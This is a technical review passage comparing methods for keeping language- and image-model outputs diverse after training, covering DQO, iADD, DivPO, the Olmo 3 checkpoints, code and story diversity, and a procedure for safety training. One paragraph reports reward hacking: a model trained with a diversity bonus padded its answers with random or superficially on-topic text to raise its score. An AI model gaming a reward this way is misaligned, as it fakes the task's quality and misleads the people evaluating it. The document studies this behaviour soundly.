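For GSM8K, the pass@10 column matters most. If two policies are right equally often, the one with the higher pass@10 must spread its correct answers over more problems, regardless of how it words them. All eight DQO settings scored higher than GRPO on pass@10, by 1.3 to 5.4 points. Single-response accuracy varied between 73.7% and 80.4% with no clear pattern as the bonus weight rose, so differences in it are probably mostly noise between runs.

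Chen and colleagues describe the gain as semantic, but all their metrics count shared words and phrases except one, for which GPT-4o mini read a file of outputs from each model and gave each file a single score. When Lee and colleagues counted different approaches to a problem, DQO beat plain GRPO only on the smaller of their two models.

The diversity bonus is also easy to exploit. When the only other reward was for a correct final answer, the model gave the answer and then added random text to raise its diversity. Chen and colleagues tried scaling the bonus by each response's similarity to the prompt, but the model learned to add superficially on-topic text. They avoided the problem by using a reward model that scores the whole response. Otherwise, the padding would have counted as diversity in a comparison at equal accuracy.

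### Fixed reward and fixed diversity in image generation

iADD, the method of Neupane and colleagues, trains an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in 20 steps. It begins by training only five of the steps and adds more in stages. While generating images for training, it also drops unpromising partial images and branches from promising ones. The rows below come from the comparison discussed earlier, in which they set out to fix reward at 0.38 and then diversity at 1.285. Reward is the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture fits its prompt.

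| Method | Reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DPOK, which has a KL penalty | 0.3582 | 1.2855 |
| B²-DiffuRL with a KL penalty | 0.3646 | 1.2784 |
| iADD with a KL penalty | 0.3800 | 1.3002 |

The caption can't be right about the iADD row, for the reason given earlier, and the DPOK row has a similar problem because its reward would have to rise from 0.358 to 0.38 without any loss of diversity. Each row looks more like the result of a single checkpoint. The ranking doesn't depend on this, because a checkpoint with more reward and more diversity than its rivals is better even when rewards aren't matched. The KL penalty doesn't seem to have helped iADD, which scored slightly higher on both measures without it.

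The diversity column is a version of the Inception Score, computed over 1,080 images for 45 prompts. It rises when images differ from the overall average, so it partly reflects across-input diversity, but it also rises when individual images are clearer. Neupane and colleagues measure differences between images of the same prompt with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual distance, in a separate comparison with two GRPO methods for images. The combination of iADD and GRPO scored 0.778, against 0.762 and 0.745 for the other two, and also had a higher reward and Inception Score than either.

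In image generators, the nearest equivalent to token temperature is the guidance scale, which sets how strongly the prompt steers the picture. A lower scale usually gives more varied images. Neupane and colleagues kept it at 5, so they did not test whether lowering it would make the baselines' images more diverse. iADD also took 7.4 GPU-hours to reach a reward of 0.388, compared with 2.6 for the simplest baseline.

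### Which gains survive

| Method | Kind of evidence | Did the trained baseline get a higher temperature? | Gain left at about equal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPL | Curves | Yes, with and without truncation | More varied chat responses than plain temperature gives; unclear against min-p |
| QEMPO | Mostly single settings | No | 1 to 3 points of linguistic diversity |
| DivPO | Curves for keywords, single checkpoints for personas | No, only the untrained model did | Far more varied personas; 13% more keywords at equal win rate, none at equal mean reward |
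| DQO | Curves, with matched points | Yes | Less repeated wording, higher pass@10 |
| iADD | Probably single checkpoints | Not applicable; guidance scale fixed | Higher reward and Inception Score together |

DQO has the best-supported gain among the language methods, because its baseline had both remedies and pass@10 doesn't depend on a diversity score. However, the evidence comes from small models and one research group. SPL's advantage over plain temperature on chat responses is also credible and has a theoretical explanation. The evidence for CD-RLHF's curiosity bonus is close in strength to the evidence for these two, since its reward was at least as high as PPO's on Reddit summaries, but it also lacks a temperature sweep of the trained baseline.

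The missing experiment for DivPO and QEMPO is to sample the existing baseline models at four or five higher temperatures, with and without min-p. This would need no training. If DPO then matched the diversity of DivPO's personas with 99% of outputs in a valid format, the case for choosing unusual training pairs would be much weaker. A team that already has a DPO model should run this sweep before retraining.

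## Separating the removal of bad outputs from narrowing among good ones

Even a carefully matched curve can be misleading, because wrong and harmful outputs also count towards diversity. In the five-answer example, where D and E are wrong, two samples from the reference model differ 69% of the time. If training removes D and E and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, that figure falls to 50%. This is a 27% loss of diversity, even though the correct answers are as varied as before.

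If a fraction $p$ of the responses to a prompt is good, the mean distance between two samples is

$$D_{\text{all}}=p^2D_{\text{good}}+2p(1-p)\,D_{\text{mixed}}+(1-p)^2D_{\text{bad}}$$

where $D_{\text{good}}$ is the mean distance between two good responses, $D_{\text{bad}}$ between two bad ones, and $D_{\text{mixed}}$ between a good one and a bad one. Training that only removes bad responses raises $p$ and leaves $D_{\text{good}}$ alone. Training that narrows the good responses lowers $D_{\text{good}}$. Both usually lower $D_{\text{all}}$.

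Matching two methods on a pass-or-fail reward gives them the same average $p$, but one method's failures can be more varied than the other's. Suppose policies X and Y are each correct half the time. Two correct answers differ 20% of the time for X and 60% of the time for Y. X's wrong answers are all different, while two wrong answers from Y differ 20% of the time. X has the higher total diversity, 0.80 against 0.70, although Y's correct answers are much more varied.

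### Diversity among the responses that pass

Quality-filtered diversity is any diversity score, such as $D_{\text{good}}$, computed only over responses that pass a quality test. In the five-answer example, $D_{\text{good}}$ is 0.5 both before and after training removes D and E. More generally, restricting the reference model to outputs above a reward floor, as in the reward-floor theorem, does not change quality-filtered diversity if the quality test uses the same floor.

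The number of passing responses is one source of bias when measuring their diversity. Suppose a prompt has four equally likely correct answers. Two passing responses contain 1.75 different answers on average, and sixteen contain 3.96. A count of different answers therefore favours the policy that passes more often. Dividing the count by the number of passing responses favours the policy that passes less often, because it gives 88% for two responses and 25% for sixteen. Mean pairwise distance avoids both problems.

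However, the set of prompts that pairwise distance covers still depends on the model, because a prompt needs at least two passing responses to have a pairwise distance. With 16 samples, a prompt that a model solves half the time almost always qualifies, but one that it solves 5% of the time qualifies only 19% of the time. A weak model's score therefore comes mostly from the prompts it solves often, while a strong model's score also covers hard ones.

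Errors in the quality test also matter more for weak models. If a checker passes 2% of wrong responses, then 28% of the responses that pass are wrong for a model that is right 5% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a model that is right 90% of the time.

Researchers can reduce these biases by using only prompts on which every model has enough passing responses, and by drawing the same number of passing responses from each model. This requires extra sampling. Collecting eight passing responses takes 16 draws on average at a pass rate of 50%, and 160 at 5%. Researchers should also report how many prompts they dropped, because the result doesn't cover them.

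### The Olmo 3 checkpoints

Karouzos and colleagues' study of Olmo 3 is the largest to apply such a filter. They compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each, all derived from one base model, on 15 tasks ranging from maths and code to summaries, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 responses per prompt at temperature 0.6, usually for 500 prompts per task, and removed any reasoning text before measuring the answers.

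The checkpoints belong to three families. Think is a reasoning model, trained with SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning. Instruct answers directly and went through the same three stages with different data. RL-Zero is a set of six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with rewards for maths, code, instruction following or a mixture. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

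| Family | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The SFT stage in the Instruct row started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of its diversity, so this round of SFT raised diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the increase to the wider range of sources in Instruct's data. That fits their finding that the same training method can have opposite effects with different data, though they didn't vary the number of sources separately.

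They also tested whether reasoning before answering causes the loss, by making the Think models skip it. Accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on the tasks with checkable answers, and they report that diversity did not recover on any task. On maths and code it didn't, but on all three summarisation tasks their own scores rose sharply:

| Task | Diversity, with reasoning | Diversity, without | Win rate, with reasoning | Win rate, without |
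|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum news | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

The win rates measure how often GPT-4.1 mini preferred a generated summary to the reference summary. The more varied summaries were also much worse, and without a quality filter it is impossible to tell how much of the extra variety a reader would want.

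### Why RL-Zero's 93% is not evidence for its method

On creative writing, the contrast between the families is even larger. GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's stories with the base model's.

| Model | Diversity | Share of base diversity | Win rate against base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 100% | – |
| Think | 0.199 | 37% | 97.3% |
| Instruct | 0.202 | 37% | 97.3% |
| RL-Zero, six models | 0.523 to 0.546 | 97% to 101% | 49% to 55% |

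RL-Zero kept the base model's variety, but its stories were no better. None of its rewards was for creative writing, so on this task it is close to an untrained copy of the base model. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of their diversity but wrote much better stories. A curve for either family could be compared with RL-Zero only if it included an earlier checkpoint with a win rate near 50%, because even the SFT checkpoints were above 93%.

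The same is true of tasks closer to RL-Zero's training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model gets 56% right on its first attempt and the RL-Zero models get 50% to 61%, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

RL-Zero's diversity falls in one case where its quality clearly rises. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the RL-Zero model trained on mixed rewards beat the base model 77% of the time and kept 49% of the base model's diversity. Instruct after DPO won 74% of its comparisons and kept 38%. RL-Zero is still ahead on both measures, which is modest evidence in its favour, but its lead in diversity is only 11 points, compared with 59 between the families' averages. Two other RL-Zero models lost over 40% of their diversity on Alpaca with little or no gain in quality, so skipping SFT and DPO doesn't reliably preserve diversity.

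Karouzos and colleagues point to one pair with equal accuracy. On algebra problems, the maths version of RL-Zero scores about 49%, as does Think with its reasoning switched off, but RL-Zero's correct answers are about twice as varied (0.119 against 0.055). Taking a majority vote over 16 answers then adds 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. However, the base model also scores about 49% with a correct-answer diversity of 0.119, so this RL-Zero model has hardly changed on the task. Think matches its accuracy only because the researchers switched off the reasoning it was trained to use. The pair therefore doesn't show how either method trades accuracy for variety.

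### How much of the loss is among correct answers

Six of the tasks have answers that a program can check. For these, Karouzos and colleagues computed the mean distance over all 16 responses and again over the correct ones, and compared the two drops from the base model. They call the part that persists among correct answers genuine narrowing. The shares in their text don't always agree with the scores in their appendix:

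| Task | Share that persists, as reported | Share calculated from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.4% | 91% to 95% |
| Maths, three tasks | 57% to 64% | 60% to 71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62% to 65% |
| HumanEval (programs) | under 10% | about 10% for Instruct |

The ranges in the last column cover Instruct and Think, and for maths also the three tasks. The MBPP gap matters most because it changes whether most of the diversity loss is attributed to removing errors or to narrowing among correct answers. For Instruct, total diversity fell by 0.222 and correct-answer diversity fell by 0.138, or 62% of the total. The remaining 38% comes from removing errors, so the text may have swapped the two shares.

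IFEval's high share, 83.4%, has a less worrying explanation. IFEval checks whether a response obeys format rules, such as length limits, regardless of how good the writing is. The filter therefore removes almost no variety in content, and the base model's diversity falls only from 0.349 over all responses to 0.333 over those that pass. Some of the variety that later disappeared may have been poor writing that followed the rules. The 83.4% shows that rule-breaking explains little of the loss, but not that the lost responses were good.

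HumanEval has the opposite problem. The base model solves 1.6% of the problems on the first try and 14% within 16 tries, so at most 23 of the 164 can count towards its correct-answer diversity. Instruct solves 98% within 16 tries, so its score covers nearly all of them. The base model's 23 problems are probably the easiest, with the most obvious solutions, which would make its correct answers look uniform and the narrowing look small. The appendix also lists the base model's accuracy as 18% in the table of filtered scores but 1.6% in the table of pass rates. The "under 10%" figure is too unreliable to support the conclusion that almost all of the lost variety on this task consisted of errors.

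A model can have much higher total diversity than another but less diversity among its correct outputs. One RL-Zero model, trained for longer on code, solves 66% of HumanEval problems on the first try. Its total diversity is 0.439, above the base model's 0.411 and nearly five times Instruct's 0.093. Among correct programs, though, its diversity is 0.071 and Instruct's is 0.091, so almost all of its apparent advantage comes from programs that don't work. The order among correct programs is the same with an embedding model made for code, 0.124 against 0.142.

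The filtered scores also make Think look slightly better than Instruct. On algebra, geometry and MBPP, Think is more accurate and its correct answers are more varied, but the differences in variety are only 0.002 to 0.006.

### Counting different outputs that work

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only usable outputs and so reached the opposite conclusion from most earlier work on alignment and diversity. They wrote 108 programming prompts that describe a function's input but not what the function should do, so a model can write any program that accepts the input. They drew 32 programs per prompt and ran each one on a fixed set of test inputs. A program is valid if it runs on all of them without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they give identical outputs on every test, however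 differently the code is written.

Their main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32. An invalid program adds nothing to the count but is still included in the 32. They measured the score for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and for versions trained with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, using three prompt styles for each. The table shows, in standard deviations, how preference-tuned models (those trained with DPO or reinforcement learning) differ from SFT models.

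| Score | Reinforcement learning against SFT | All preference-tuned against SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance, all programs | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Different valid programs out of 32 | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Different behaviour, valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |

Preference tuning reduces diversity as measured by embedding distance, which is the familiar result, but it increases the number of different valid programs. Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models repeat themselves more. Shypula and colleagues explain that these models write so many more valid programs that they still produce more different ones. For DPO alone, the increase over SFT in different valid programs was small and not statistically significant.

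An invented example shows how both results can hold. If an SFT model writes 32 programs, and 10 of them are valid and different from each other, its score is 10/32, or 31%. If a preference-tuned model writes 24 valid programs out of 32, and these are of 15 different kinds, its score is 15/32, or 47%, even though 9 of its valid programs are repeats.

For the valid-only comparison, the paper uses a pairwise score instead of the share of distinct programs, because that share depends on sample size. For the same model, it fell as the number of valid programs grew. Anyone reusing the pairwise score should check the formula, since the main text counts a valid program and an invalid one as different, while the appendix gives that pair zero.

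The validity test is also lenient, since a program that returns its input unchanged passes. Nobody judged whether the programs did anything interesting. Under a stricter test, which required a program to return a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, reinforcement learning again beat SFT by a wide margin.

The same researchers repeated the comparison on 100 story prompts, with GPT-4.1 mini judging both the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. They multiplied each pair's dissimilarity by the quality of both stories. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models and their Llama base model, averaged over the three prompt styles:

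| Model | Quality | Dissimilarity | Dissimilarity weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 32.9 | 71.7 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57.2 | 58.6 | 19.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 88.4 | 31.6 | 19.2 |
| SFT, DPO and PPO | 89.1 | 28.2 | 18.8 |

The reversal is clear between the base model and the trained ones, but the weighted score is flat after SFT because the gain in quality and the loss of variety cancel out. This is hard to reconcile with the advantage of 2.76 standard deviations that Shypula and colleagues report for reinforcement learning over SFT on stories. In their smaller follow-up with ten story prompts, the advantage wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that preference tuning gives more usable variety than SFT is therefore much stronger for code than for fiction.

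The count of different valid programs is useful to someone who will generate 32 programs and keep the ones that run, while the valid-only score is for checking whether training narrowed the good outputs. The count also tends to rise with stronger optimisation, which usually raises the pass rate. When methods have equal pass rates on every prompt, the two scores largely agree, which is another reason to match methods before comparing them.

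### Good answers that disagree

Filtering by correctness works for maths and code but not for questions on which reasonable people disagree. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural contrast such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained models to prefer one side, then tested them on new questions. A quality filter would pass both answers to every question, so any loss of diversity here is narrowing among good outputs.

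With SFT, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions early in the first pass over the data. The longer they trained, the worse they became at answering from the other side when prompted to. A weaker KL penalty also made this worse in both RLHF and DPO. In most failures, the model could no longer recognise which answer matched the requested view. Training it only to recognise the views restored much of the lost ability and mostly kept its default preference.

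A model that gives one view by default may still be able to give others on request, or it may have lost that ability. Sampling 16 answers to a neutral prompt doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who test models on contested questions should also ask for each view explicitly and check whether the model can supply it.

### A procedure for safety training

Safety training is supposed to reduce variety on harmful requests. A model that used to give ten different explanations of how to make a weapon has improved if it now gives the same refusal every time. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of what output diversity means in different settings, describes the resulting conflict between the consistent outputs needed for safety and the varied outputs valued in creative use. A safety team needs to know how much its training also reduces variety on harmless requests.

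A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study that matches safety methods on harmful-output rate and then compares their diversity on benign prompts. Related studies measure other side effects. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) compares methods by a safety score averaged over four datasets and a general capability score averaged over six. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) reports how often a model's answers to ordinary instructions beat a baseline and how often it refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The following procedure adds a measurement of diversity to those that such studies already make.

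1. **Train each method at several strengths**, starting from the same model, and keep that model in the comparison.
2. **Measure the harmful-output rate on harmful requests**, with several responses to each. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) evaluated models five times at each stage of fine-tuning and found enough variation in how toxic the responses were to recommend repeated testing. A judge should score harm separately from compliance, since a model can comply with a harmful-sounding request in a harmless way. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) also shows that safety judgments are unreliable for incoherent responses, so those need their own category.
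3. **Sample at least 16 responses to each benign prompt.** The prompts should include open-ended requests, contested questions, and harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. **Sort the benign responses** into refusals, poor answers and acceptable answers, and report the share of each.
5. **Compute diversity over the acceptable answers only**, on prompts where every method has enough of them, and compare methods at equal harmful-output rates.

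To match methods on harm, researchers need about 6,700 independent responses per method for an 80% chance of telling a harmful-output rate of 4% from one of 5% at the usual 5% significance level. Repeated responses to one prompt aren't independent, so the real number is higher. Researchers should normally measure reward and diversity on the same samples, but here they deliberately use different prompts because the diversity in question is a side effect. The share of poor benign answers therefore matters, because the harmful-output rate doesn't reflect it.

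Refusals need separate treatment because they can raise or lower total diversity. *Safety Instincts* (2025) tested four aligned models on 1,000 jailbreak attempts, and refusals had clearly lower average entropy per token than harmful responses. A model that always refuses certain benign prompts will therefore look uniform on them, but one that refuses them only sometimes can look more varied, because refusals are very different from answers.

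Suppose, using invented numbers, that two safety methods, A and B, start from a model that gives harmful outputs to 30% of harmful requests. Diversity is the mean embedding distance between outputs. The distance is 0.8 between a refusal and an answer, and 0.05 between two refusals. Every answer to a benign prompt is acceptable, and each run has the same refusal rate on every benign prompt.

| Run | Harmful outputs | Benign refusals | Diversity, all responses | Diversity, answers only |
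|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A, weak | 10% | 4% | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| A, default | 4% | 8% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| B, default | 10% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| B, strong | 4% | 20% | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Measured over all responses, B looks more diverse than both A and the starting model, and training it harder seems to increase its diversity. The extra diversity comes from the difference between answers and refusals. If the strong version of B always refused one fifth of the prompts and never refused the rest, its refusal rate would be the same but its total diversity would be 0.25.

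Removing refusals isn't enough to make the comparison fair, because the methods can still differ in how many harmful outputs they leave. At their default settings, B's answers are slightly more diverse than A's (0.35 against 0.34), but B leaves more than twice as many harmful outputs. At a harmful-output rate of 10%, A's answers score 0.37 and B's score 0.35. At 4%, A's score 0.34 and B's score 0.30. A's answers are more diverse at both rates, and A also refuses fewer harmless requests.
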